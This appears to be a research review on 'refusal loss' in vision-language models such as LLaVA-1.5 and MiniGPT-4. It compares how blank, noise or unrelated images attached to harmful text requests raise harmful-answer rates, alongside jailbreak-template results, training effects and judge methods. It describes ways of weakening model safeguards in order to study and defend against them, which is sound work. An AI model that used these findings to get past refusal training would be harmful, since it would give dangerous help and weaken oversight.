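# Refusal loss in vision-language models when a harmful text request comes with a blank, noise or unrelated image

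## How an image and a request reach the model, and how refusal loss is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and the language model processes those vectors together with the words of the request. LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, three early open assistants of this kind, appeared in 2023. Each uses a small trained connector to join an image encoder to an already trained text-only language model, called the backbone.

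Vision-language assistants refuse many harmful text-only requests, such as requests for help with a theft. They refuse fewer when an image is attached, even a blank one. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to about a quarter of their requests without an image and to over half with a blank image. Refusal loss is this rise in harmful answers, or the matching fall in refusals, when an image is added to the same text. Not every model shows it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that refuse almost as often, or more often, when a blank image is added.

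### From picture to answer

LLaVA has the simplest construction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took two existing networks: CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions, and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. For an image X, the encoder g computes a set of feature vectors, g(X). Their length does not match that of the vectors inside the language model, so a projector, in LLaVA a single trained matrix W, converts them:

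H = W · g(X)

Each vector in H has the same number of dimensions as a word vector. The image and word vectors enter the language model as one sequence, which the model processes as it did text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from all that precedes it, emits one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. The model generates refusals the same way, so anything in the sequence, including the image vectors, can affect whether it refuses.

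A blank image takes up as much of that sequence as a detailed one. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor model, LLaVA-1.5, which has a two-layer projector and an encoder that accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), the encoder divides each image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which produces 576 vectors. A one-sentence request has perhaps 20 or 30 tokens.

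LLaVA's training had two stages, and the image encoder's weights stayed fixed in both. The first stage used 595,000 pairs of images and captions and updated only the matrix W. The second updated both W and the language model on 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations about photographs, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. LLaVA's language model began as Vicuna, but this second stage changed its weights.

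MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP are both based on *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). BLIP-2 has a small network, the Q-Former, between the image encoder and the language model. The Q-Former uses 32 learned query vectors to extract information from the encoder's output, and it returns 32 vectors whatever the image's resolution. A linear layer converts these to the length the language model takes as input, and they go in front of the text.

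In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the image encoder, the Q-Former and Vicuna frozen and trained one linear layer connecting the Q-Former to Vicuna. They trained it first on about 5 million captioned images, then on some 3,500 longer image descriptions. The second stage took seven minutes on a single graphics processor. The image vectors are placed in the user's turn, just before the instruction.

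Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, also froze the encoder and the language model, but tuned the Q-Former on 13 datasets of captions, questions and conversations. They gave the Q-Former the text of the instruction so that it would extract the features relevant to the task. The vectors for a blank image can therefore change with the request, even though the image adds nothing to it. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the same blank file always gives the same vectors.

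| Model | Backbone in its own paper | Connector | Vectors per image | Parts changed by training on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 1.5, 7B or 13B | Two-layer projector | 576 | Projector and language model |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | Q-Former and linear layer | 32 | Linear layer only |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna 7B or 13B, or FlanT5 | Q-Former and linear layer | 32 | Q-Former; language model frozen |

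### Where refusal comes from

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, often using human raters' preferences between answers. For these backbones, the refusal training used text. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a multimodal model inherits its defence against harmful text from its underlying language model. How much it inherits depends on the backbone. Vicuna v1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 28.93% of the study's 750 harmful instructions, while Llama-2-Chat-7B, a Meta model with extensive safety training, did so for 0.13%.

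Models with the same name can have different backbones. The MiniGPT-4 in that experiment used Llama-2-Chat-7B instead of the original paper's Vicuna, so its refusal figures are for a model that was much more cautious to begin with.

The later training on images did little to extend refusal to requests that come with pictures. LLaVA's developers list conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions as its image training data, and MiniGPT-4's developers list captions and descriptions. InstructBLIP's datasets are mostly captioning and question answering. None of these sets has a category for harmful requests paired with refusals. Any refusal the finished model shows with an image attached therefore has to carry over from its text training, and Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that it carries over badly.

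Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Uncontrolled Variable* why a blank image should make no difference to a model's decision. They attach a byte-identical image file to every request in a condition. Because the image never varies, it holds no information about any one request, so a model that decides based on what someone asks should decide the same way with or without it.

LLaVA-1.5 refused less often when an image was present. Zhang and colleagues take seriously the objection that a model could reasonably treat an attached image as a sign of risk, since people may attach images more often when they ask about sensitive matters. Testing a model from outside cannot show whether real users do this, but if they do, it would only justify more refusals when an image is present.

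Attaching an image also changes several things at once. It can alter the provider's preprocessing and the format in which the request reaches the model, and it runs the vision encoder and adds vectors to the input. The number of added vectors can vary widely with image size. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025, turns a blank canvas into 64, 256 or 2,304 vectors depending on its size in pixels. A difference between the "no image" and "blank image" conditions therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, and separating them requires further controls.

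### The compared conditions

Five conditions recur in this research. The wording of the harmful request is the same in all of them.

| Condition | Model | What comes with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Text-only model, before any training on images | Nothing |
| Text-only | Finished vision-language model | Nothing |
| Blank | Finished vision-language model | A canvas of one colour |
| Noise | Finished vision-language model | An image of random pixel values, or a photograph covered in noise |
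| Unrelated photograph | Finished vision-language model | An ordinary harmless picture |

The blank, noise and unrelated pictures are all uninformative images: they say nothing about the request. Writing R for the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, the total change from the backbone to the finished model with a blank image splits into two parts:

R(blank) − R(backbone) = [R(text-only) − R(backbone)] + [R(blank) − R(text-only)]

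The first bracket measures the effect of training on images, since neither condition includes an image. The second measures the effect of the image itself, since the model is the same on both sides, and only this effect is refusal loss as defined above. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP keep the backbone frozen, so the language model's weights are identical in the backbone and text-only conditions. Any gap between those two conditions must come from something other than the weights, such as a different prompt format or different generation settings.

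Published figures use different baselines. Li and colleagues report changes relative to the backbone with their 2024 results, so those figures combine the effects of training on images and of the image itself. Isolating the image's effect takes another subtraction. Liu and colleagues treat the finished model's text-only answers as the backbone's. That would be nearly right for MiniGPT-4, but two of their three models are versions of LLaVA-1.5, whose language model changed during training on images. Their results therefore provide evidence about the effect of the image, but not about the effect of the training.

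The images also differ between studies. Li and colleagues used a blank canvas of 500 by 500 pixels, while Zhang and colleagues used white canvases of several sizes. For their noise condition, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the original photographs to try to destroy their meaning, but it is unclear how much of the scene survived. The safe images in the 2026 test by Li and colleagues come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Liu and colleagues also used COCO, but for one of their two datasets they retrieved a picture related to each prompt, so that condition is closer to a harmless related photograph than to an unrelated one.

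In all five conditions above, the text contains the entire harmful request. Uninformative images differ from attack images, which carry harmful content or have pixels optimised against the model. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists such attacks separately from the weakening of refusal through training on images.

### Harmful answers and refusals

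The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Papers usually call it the attack success rate (ASR), or the unsafe rate, even where the only "attack" is a blank image. For N requests with answers y₁ to y_N, and a judge J that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, it is

R = [J(y₁) + J(y₂) + … + J(y_N)] / N

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines to answer. It and the harmful-response rate need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither harmful nor a refusal. In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests with no image. It refuses 60, answers 25 harmfully and gives 15 replies that do neither, such as off-topic replies or general safety advice. The refusal rate is 60% and the harmful-response rate is 25%. When a blank image is added to each request, the model refuses 40, answers 30 harmfully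 and describes an empty white picture in the other 30. The refusal rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, and the harmful-response rate has risen by 5. A paper that reported only the fall in refusals would suggest much more damage than one that reported only the rise in harmful answers.

A reply may also open with an apology and then supply the harmful instructions. A judge that searches for stock phrases will count it as a refusal, while a judge that assesses content will count it as harmful.

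The measured refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the judge. The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts judges into human annotators, fixed rules such as a search for certain words, and other models. Li and colleagues used Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier that its developers trained on human feedback about harmful content. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each answer was safe, and counted "safe" as a refusal. In the invented case without an image, this would give a refusal rate of 75%, since the 15 stray replies are harmless. In 2026 Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response as refusing or complying. The same 15 replies contain no refusal, so a judge with only those two labels would probably mark them as compliance and leave the refusal rate at 60%. These two judges would disagree in the same way about a model that starts to ramble when it receives an image.

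A model can also reach a high refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing everything, so this rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become more careful about harm or just less willing to answer. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

The last source of error is chance. Zhang and colleagues compare each request's outcome with and without the image, using McNemar's test. The test ignores requests whose outcome stayed the same and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. They also collect all the conditions of a comparison in a single run, because their models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. In three separate runs without any image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%,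 54% and 53% of borderline but harmless requests, so a gap of two or three points between figures from different runs is within the normal variation.

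## Blank images: how much refusal is lost, and how much of the loss comes from training

In 2024, Li and colleagues ran an early controlled test of blank images as groundwork for an attack that hides harmful content in pictures. They had GPT-4 list 50 harmful keywords in each of five areas: violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each keyword, 750 in all. Each instruction contains one harmful element, and the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid openly harmful words such as "illegal". The requests are direct and mildly worded, with no role-play or other trick to get around a refusal.

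The researchers tested each model in the backbone, text-only and blank conditions, and also with a harmful picture that matched the keyword. Beaver-dam-7B judged every answer. Averaged over the five areas, the harmful-response rates without an image and with the blank one were:

| Model | Text-only (%) | Blank image (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.13 | 54.13 | +28.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA version | 26.67 | 51.73 | +25.06 |
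| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.67 | 34.00 | +25.33 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.80 | 8.80 | +6.00 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.00 | 23.33 | +23.33 |
| GPT-4V | 4.80 | 3.87 | −0.93 |

The LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 was trained the same way but with far fewer adjustable weights. MiniGPT-v2 is the successor to MiniGPT-4. The last two models are commercial systems from Google and OpenAI.

LLaVA-1.5 gave 196 harmful answers without an image and 406 with the blank one. MiniGPT-4 went from 21 to 66, a much smaller rise in percentage points, but its rate tripled. GPT-4V was the exception, with harmful answers falling from 36 to 29. That drop is small enough to be chance, so it is better read as no refusal loss than as increased caution. All six models date from 2023. Most of the newer models Li and colleagues tested in 2026 show no refusal loss, and Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse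 more harmless requests.

Gemini Pro Vision gave no harmful answers in 750 text-only attempts, but this baseline may not measure refusal, because a block by the provider's own filter or an error message would also count as a harmless answer. Li and colleagues do not explain the result. The rate for the model's backbone, 7.50%, does not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 750, so some requests to Google's service probably went unscored. The model did give harmful answers with a blank image attached, but the rise to 23.33% may not show how much refusal was lost.

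Errors by the judge, Beaver-dam-7B, are a smaller worry. Three human annotators labelled answers from LLaVA-1.5 and marked 88.9% as harmful on average, where the classifier marked 90.3%. The classifier's figures in that check match those for the paper's strongest attack images, under which nearly every answer was harmful, so the agreement gives little information about how often it mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one. Such mistakes would matter most for low rates, such as MiniGPT-4's 2.80%. They could hardly account for LLaVA-1.5's 210 extra harmful answers, unless a blank image made the classifier more likely to mark harmless answers as harmful.

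### Separating the image from the training

If we also include the backbone's rate, we can split the total change into the two steps described earlier, the first from training on images and the second from the image itself.

| Model | Language model during training on images | Backbone (%) | Backbone to text-only (points) | Text-only to blank (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | All weights tuned | 28.93 | −2.80 | +28.00 |
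| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA version | Small added matrices tuned | 28.93 | −2.26 | +25.06 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Small added matrices tuned | 0.13 | +8.54 | +25.33 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Frozen | 0.13 | +2.67 | +6.00 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Undisclosed | 7.50 | −7.50 | +23.33 |
| GPT-4V | Undisclosed | 1.07 | +3.73 | −0.93 |

LLaVA-1.5 loses no refusals in the first step. Its text-only rate is slightly below Vicuna's, so on these requests all of its loss appears when an image is added. Li and colleagues report an increase of 25.20 points from the backbone, which understates the image's effect by almost three points. The baseline matters more for MiniGPT-v2, where a quarter of the reported 33.87-point increase was already present without an image.

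MiniGPT-4's first step is a useful check on the method because its language model stayed frozen. Harmful answers still rose from 1 to 21, so a change of 2.67 points can come from the prompt format or generation settings alone. Differences of two or three points elsewhere in that column are therefore weak evidence about training. If MiniGPT-v2's format had a similar effect, training could account for about 6 of its 8.54 points, though the two formats may not be equivalent. The first step is even weaker evidence for the two commercial models. Li and colleagues used Gemini Pro and GPT-4 as the backbones, but neither company has published how its text model and its image model are related.

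In its second step, MiniGPT-4's harmful answers rose from 21 to 66, again with the language model's weights unchanged. Placing vectors from a blank image in front of the request was therefore enough to cause some refusal loss without any change to the language model.

Training may still have contributed to LLaVA-1.5's 28-point loss. A full comparison would test the model before and after training on images, each time with and without an image. The backbone cannot accept an image, so the model cannot be tested with one before that training. Any damage from training that appears only when an image is present therefore counts as the image's effect. LLaVA's training could well have caused such damage. Its image examples had no category for refusals, so it could have taught the model to answer whenever there is an image, without changing its behaviour on plain text.

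MiniGPT-4 comes closest to filling the empty cell because its language model was frozen, but its developers had trained its linear layer to elicit image descriptions. Its 6-point loss of refusals is not directly comparable with LLaVA-1.5's 28-point loss, because MiniGPT-4's backbone refused far more readily.

### What training does to text-only refusal

The first step for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that training on images did not worsen its handling of harmful text. But two other groups also compared LLaVA-1.5 with its backbone, Vicuna 1.5 7B, and found a loss of refusal even on requests without an image.

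*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) gave the same text to backbones and finished models. It used AdvBench's 500 harmful instructions, both as written and with an added order to begin the answer with a phrase of agreement. It also used XSTest's 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as how to shoot a photo. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a harmful answer.

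Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained their own models with LLaVA-1.5's recipe. They first removed every training example whose text a safety classifier flagged as unsafe or whose image a detector flagged as explicit, to rule out harmful examples as the cause. They then tested the models on SorryBench, a general set of unsafe instructions, and WildJailbreak, which uses tactics people have tried on real chatbots. They report the same results for their Vicuna-based model as for the public LLaVA-1.5.

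All the rates below come from tests without an image.

| Requests | Tested by | Judge | Vicuna 1.5 7B (%) | LLaVA-1.5 7B (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 direct instructions | Li and colleagues | Beaver-dam-7B | 28.93 | 26.13 | −2.80 |
| AdvBench | Zong and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 3.28 | 6.45 | +3.17 |
| AdvBench with forced opening | Zong and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 69.42 | 78.27 | +8.85 |
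| XSTest, unsafe questions | Zong and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 9.50 | 26.50 | +17.00 |
| SorryBench and WildJailbreak | Lee and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 11.6 | 58.7 | +47.1 |

On plain instructions, the training effect is about three points either way. It is larger where the text pushes the model towards an answer, and far larger on WildJailbreak, which includes jailbreak tactics. In Lee and colleagues' other model, based on Llama-2-Chat, the harmful-response rate rose from 6.5 to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9 to 58.1% on WildJailbreak. The combined average rose from 10.4 to 54.4%, close to the WildJailbreak figures, so WildJailbreak evidently has most of the weight in it.

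Disguised requests probably explain part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues, but they cannot explain all of it, because XSTest's unsafe questions contain no tricks and LLaVA-1.5 still lost 17 points on them. The judges also differ. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, compared a search for refusal phrases with a classifier on the same answers and found that the two agreed about as often as they would by chance. Vicuna's own rate ranges from 3 to 69% across the table, so the rows do not measure the same quantity on the same scale, and comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

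The evidence of a training effect is more consistent for the Llama-2 backbone. Zong and colleagues found that MiniGPT-v2 answered 19.04% of the plain AdvBench instructions, while Llama-2-Chat answered none. Li and colleagues measured a rise of 8.54 points for the same pair, and Lee and colleagues' model refused less often on both of their sets. The effect may be easier to see with this backbone because a model that answers almost no harmful requests before training has more refusals to lose.

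Lee and colleagues found that training reduced the Llama-2 model's refusals without lowering its general performance. It averaged 51.4% both before and after training on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, and its refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. Llama-2-Chat was extremely cautious, and its users would have been glad to lose some of those refusals. Zong and colleagues saw the same general shift towards answering in all the models they tested.

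The two groups disagree about this shift for Vicuna. In Zong and colleagues' test, refusal of the safe questions fell from 26% for Vicuna to about 9% for LLaVA-1.5. In Lee and colleagues' test, it barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%, while harmful answers rose by 47 points. If Lee and colleagues are right, LLaVA-1.5 lost refusals mainly on harmful requests, but if Zong and colleagues are right, much of the loss is a general drop in refusals, on safe and harmful requests alike.

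### Forgetting, or the image?

Researchers disagreed about what caused these results. One explanation is forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task gets worse at an old one it is no longer trained on, in this case refusal. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) argued for this explanation in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, after comparing three vision-language models with their backbones. They asked 40 questions from eight prohibited areas, both alone and after four jailbreak prompts, and labelled all 1,800 responses by hand as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable. LLaVA-1.5 13B's rate of harmful responses was 27.5 percentage points higher than its backbone's with the jailbreak prompts and 6 points higher without them.

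The study's hand labelling is a strength, but its design cannot support its explanation. The vision-language models always received an image, either related to the question or all white. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used the white image to simulate text-only generation, but Li and colleagues found that a blank image doubled LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers, so it is a poor substitute for no image. The 27.5 points therefore combine the effects of training and of adding an image, and the study cannot separate them without a text-only condition. On the plain questions, 6 points is only two or three questions out of 40.

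Guo and colleagues instead attributed the weakness of these models to the image input, and explicitly rejected forgetting and fine-tuning as the cause. Their evidence comes from activations, the vectors of internal values that a model computes at each layer. They took last-layer activations for safe and unsafe instructions and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE. In the backbones, the two kinds of instruction formed distinct groups. The finished models mostly kept the groups apart on text alone, but the groups overlapped when the input included images.

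The text-only result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding for LLaVA-1.5. The image result is weaker than it looks, because Guo and colleagues averaged activations over the words for text alone, but over words and image vectors together for text with an image. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image vectors against perhaps 25 words, so about 96% of the average comes from the image. The image usually comes before the request, and a language model of this type computes each position only from what precedes it, so activations at the image positions are identical whatever request follows. A safe and an unsafe instruction about the same picture would therefore land close together in such a plot even if the model distinguished them perfectly.

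The plots also do not show how often a model refuses. A model can represent harmful and harmless text differently and still answer both, and Lee and colleagues measured the text-only losses from the models' answers. Guo and colleagues are right that adding an image causes a loss of refusal that text-only tests miss. But their evidence does not exclude a separate loss from training, and there is good evidence of one in models built on Llama-2-Chat.

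The two effects may well matter for different requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on 100 harmful instructions with and without a blank image. The model gave harmful answers to 15% without the image and 34% with it. When they wrapped such instructions in jailbreak prompts, the rate was 42% without an image and 46% with a blank one, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. These results fit the idea that a blank image mainly weakens refusal of plain requests and has little effect when the wording has already overcome the refusal. The study did not test the backbone language model alone, so it cannot show how much of the 42% came from training.

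### Whether tuning more of the model costs more refusals

Li and colleagues drew a further conclusion from their table: the more parameters training on images changes, the less of the backbone's alignment survives. Their models cover three levels of change. Between MiniGPT-4's frozen language model and LLaVA-1.5's fully tuned one lie MiniGPT-v2 and the second version of LLaVA-1.5, with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes:

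W′ = W + B · A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Training instead adjusts B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

The claim rests on two comparisons. MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 share a backbone, and with a blank image their harmful-response rates were 8.80% and 34.00%, respectively. But the models differ in their training data as well as in the number of tuned weights. MiniGPT-4 was trained on image captions and descriptions. According to Zong and colleagues, MiniGPT-v2's training data also included Unnatural Instructions, a collection of text tasks written by a language model. Training on text instructions could reduce refusals by itself, regardless of how many weights were tuned.

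The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 are a fairer comparison, and there is almost no gap between them. With a blank image, full tuning gave 54.13% and LoRA 51.73%, a difference of 18 answers in 750, which could easily be due to chance. Without an image, LoRA was higher by four answers. Li and colleagues based their claim on the harmful-image setting, where full tuning was worse by about 5 percentage points.

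Zong and colleagues made the same comparison on text alone and got the opposite result. The LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5 were less safe than the fully tuned versions at both model sizes and on all three measures. The 7B model answered 6.45% of plain AdvBench requests after full tuning and 10.62% after LoRA. On XSTest's unsafe questions, the corresponding rates were 26.50% and 31.00%.

They suspected that the difference between the two methods came from LLaVA's training data. The safety classifier Llama Guard had flagged 247 examples in it as unsafe, including sexual content and jailbreak prompts, and LoRA may learn more readily from a small number of such examples. After they removed the flagged examples and retrained the models, the 7B models scored 5.77% and 5.96% on AdvBench and 22.50% and 21.50% on XSTest, so most of the difference was gone.

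At 7B, cleaning the data did not restore refusal to the level of the backbone, Vicuna, which had answered only 9.50% of those XSTest questions. At 13B, the fully tuned model came within one point of its backbone on XSTest but remained nearly 14 points worse on AdvBench with the forced opening. Harmful examples therefore explain some of the training effect, but a good part of it remains unexplained. Lee and colleagues also saw large losses, even though they filtered their data before training.

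Lee and colleagues designed their experiments to answer a different question, but the experiments are also relevant to the number of parameters. Earlier work on text-only models had linked layers 6 to 14 with recognising and declining malicious requests. Lee and colleagues repeated the training of their Llama-2 model, freezing different groups of its 32 layers.

| Frozen layers | Number frozen | Text-only harmful-response rate (%) | Accuracy on image tasks (%) |
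|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.6 | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 9 | 41.3 | 65.2 |
| 15 to 31 | 17 | 61.6 | 48.3 |

Freezing the nine middle layers reduced harmful answers by 17 points and left accuracy on image tasks intact. Freezing 17 layers did not reduce harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the benefit does not come simply from tuning fewer parameters. The model with no frozen layers gave harmful answers 58.6% of the time in this comparison but 54.4% in the paper's main results, so differences of about four points may not be meaningful. The 17-point reduction is much larger than that, and freezing the middle layers also helped with Vicuna as the backbone, where the rate fell from 58.7% to 47.6%.

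The size of a layer's change during training also did not predict whether holding that layer fixed would help. Lee and colleagues compared activations before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was near 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. Although the deepest layers changed most, holding them fixed did not help. For text-only refusal, the location of the changes therefore mattered more than their number or size. Even the best choice of layers to hold fixed left the model at 41.3%, about four times the backbone's 10.4%.

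None of these freezing experiments included a blank image, so they don't show whether Li and colleagues' claim holds for refusal loss. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same backbone, connector and data, tuning the language model in one and freezing it in the other, and then measure how often each refuses with and without a blank image. LLaVA's first training stage keeps the language model frozen, so the model it produces could serve as the frozen copy.

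## Blank, noise and unrelated images compared on the same requests

Li and colleagues' 2024 results leave open whether the loss is specific to blank images. A model that learned mostly from photographs could be reacting to how unusual a blank image is. One way to check is to attach different kinds of image to the same requests, as Liu and colleagues did with two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and a closely related model. Harmless photographs, blank images and photographs covered in noise all sharply increased harmful answers to openly harmful requests, and the rates for the three kinds of image were within seven points of each other.

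### Five versions of each request

The models were the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, a 7B model with the same kind of image encoder and backbone.

The requests came from two collections, VLSafe and JailbreakLLMs. VLSafe has 1,110 malicious requests, each with a harmless picture that the model does not need in order to answer. JailbreakLLMs has 390 prompts from Reddit, Discord, other websites and open datasets, on topics such as malware and physical harm. Liu and colleagues dropped two topics unrelated to safety and paired the remaining 330 prompts with COCO photographs.

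Each request went to the models in five forms: alone, with a written caption of its photograph, with the photograph itself, with a blank image, and with the photograph after the researchers had added Gaussian noise to it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers. The 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference paper report the same harmful-response rates:

| Model | Requests | Text only (%) | Text and caption (%) | Photograph (%) | Blank image (%) | Noisy photograph (%) |
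|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | 1.91 | 5.52 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSafe | 0.68 | 1.25 | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 |
| ShareGPT4V | VLSafe | 4.13 | 5.32 | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakLLMs | 12.73 | 4.85 | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | JailbreakLLMs | 3.03 | 1.82 | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 |
| ShareGPT4V | JailbreakLLMs | 10.23 | 8.33 | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 |

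On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to about 2% of requests without a picture and to between 57 and 62% with one. Changing the kind of picture changed the rate by less than 5 points. Adding a picture raised the rate by 31 to 38 points for the 13B model and by 48 to 53 points for ShareGPT4V. In these models, an ordinary harmless photograph raised the rate about as much as a blank image did.

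The caption results make the content of the scene an unlikely explanation for most of the loss. A caption describes the photograph to the language model without adding image vectors. If the scene were distracting the model, or making a harmful request look more innocent, a caption should have had some of the same effect. On VLSafe, the caption raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate by 3.6 points, while the photograph raised it by 59.6. On JailbreakLLMs, captions lowered the rate in all three models. However, a caption is much shorter than the 576 vectors of an image, so this comparison does not control for input length.

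The losses on JailbreakLLMs were much smaller, between 9 and 14 points depending on the model and the picture. The gaps between pictures were 4 to 5 points, about as large as on VLSafe, so they made up a much larger share of the loss. The finding that the kind of picture hardly matters therefore applies mainly to VLSafe's plain requests.

It is also unclear how strong the JailbreakLLMs prompts are. Without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 12.73% of them. In the *VLM-GUARD* experiments, the same model gave harmful answers to 42% of harmful instructions wrapped in jailbreak prompts. The JailbreakLLMs prompts may be weaker, or the judge may have been more lenient. The smaller losses may therefore not be typical of jailbreak prompts in general.

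### No fixed order among the pictures

No type of image consistently produced the highest number of harmful answers. Photographs produced the most in the two 7B models on VLSafe, but the fewest in the other four combinations of model and request set. Blank images produced the most in LLaVA-1.5-13B on both request sets, and noisy photographs produced the most in the 7B models on JailbreakLLMs.

Chance could explain many of these differences. On JailbreakLLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 71 harmful answers with photographs, 79 with blank images and 85 with noisy photographs, out of 330 each time. The VLSafe gaps of 4 to 5 points in the 7B models are borderline if we treat the conditions as separate samples. The 13B model's gap of 6.7 points between photographs and blank images is harder to attribute to chance. Photographs also led to the fewest harmful answers on JailbreakLLMs in all three models, but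 the models have similar parts and answered the same prompts, so this is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

The scoring could also have lowered the figures for photographs. Liu and colleagues count any safe answer as a refusal, including a harmless description of the picture. A photograph gives a model more to describe than a blank canvas does, so a model that had stopped refusing might have described photographs more often. The rates alone cannot show whether this happened.

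The rates also appear to be based on different numbers of requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 61.53% on VLSafe with photographs corresponds to 683 answers out of 1,110, while its 56.87% with blank images corresponds to 505 out of 888. Neither rate gives a whole number of answers with the other total. This is probably because Liu and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset to calibrate a method for restoring refusal, which leaves 888 VLSafe requests. They apparently scored some conditions on the full set and others on the remainder. If they chose the 20% at random, this would shift a rate by about a point, which is trivial beside a 55-point loss but matters for a 4-point gap between two kinds of picture.

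The paper is also inconsistent about how well its photographs matched the JailbreakLLMs prompts. According to the main text, each prompt was paired with a related COCO image, but according to the appendix, the image was retrieved at random. If the appendix is right, the photographs are strictly unrelated to the prompts. The VLSafe images were harmless and not needed to answer the requests, but they came paired with them, so some may be related.

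### Jailbreak prompts with four kinds of picture

*JailBreakV* (2024), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks, has a similar comparison for the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. It covers three families of text attack, labelled template, persuasion and logic, each with natural photographs, noise, blank images and pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The generated pictures relate to the request, while the other three kinds serve as uninformative or ordinary images. The harmful-response rates were:

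| Model | Text attack | Natural photograph (%) | Noise (%) | Blank image (%) | Generated picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Template | 62.9 | 64.7 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Persuasion | 26.3 | 27.8 | 31.3 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Logic | 54.1 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Template | 68.5 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Persuasion | 21.3 | 26.3 | 22.2 | 29.0 |
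| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Logic | 44.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 55.4 |

The rates for photographs, noise and blank images were again within 6.7 points of each other, and their order again varied. Natural photographs had the lowest rate of the three in four of the six rows, which resembles Liu and colleagues' result on JailbreakLLMs. Because the judges and prompts were different, this is some evidence that photographs are slightly less harmful than blank or noise images when the text is a jailbreak prompt, though only by a few points.

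*JailBreakV* concludes that the image contributes very little to the success of a text-based jailbreak. Its template results support this, since the four pictures differ by about 3 points at most. The persuasion and logic results fit less well, because changing from a natural photograph to a generated picture raised harmful answers by 8 to 14 points in both models.

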